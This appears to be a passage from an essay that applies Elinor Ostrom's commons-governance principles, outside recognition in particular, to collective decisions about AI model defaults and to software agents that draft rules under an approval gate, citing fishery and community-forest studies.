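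A developer could make a representative group's decisions binding only on defaults that users can change, such as tone, and keep the final decision on dangerous content. For everything else, it could show participants the actual wording, publish a reason for each refusal and let them vote again after reading the reason. OpenAI has published its data and some of its reasons, so it would mainly have to add the second vote.

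### Ostrom's principle of outside recognition

The Oracle framework uses two of Elinor Ostrom's eight principles, but not the one that deals directly with outside authorities, which says that governments should not challenge a community's right to devise its own institutions. Ostrom reasoned that if officials claim that only they can make rules, anyone who wants to break a local rule can ask those officials to set it aside, and everyone else then has less reason to follow it.

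One of Ostrom's examples was a fishing community in Nova Scotia whose members had their own rules about who could fish where. Canadian federal officials did not recognise these rules, and she judged the arrangement fragile. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies of her principles and found them well supported overall. Chhatre and Agrawal (2009) compared 80 community forests in ten countries and found that forests where local people had more freedom to make rules tended to store more carbon and provide more for livelihoods. This is a correlation, and governments may have left communities alone where the forest was already in good condition.

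The principle allows an approval gate. A fire officer can refuse an unsafe exception and still recognise the agents' right to make rules, as long as the officer leaves the drafting to them and does not cancel rules that endanger nobody. The forest study measured communities' freedom to make rules, not the effect of an outside veto, so it supports leaving the drafting to the group more clearly than it supports any particular limit on refusals. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for software agents, whose designer can change the agents as well as the rules.
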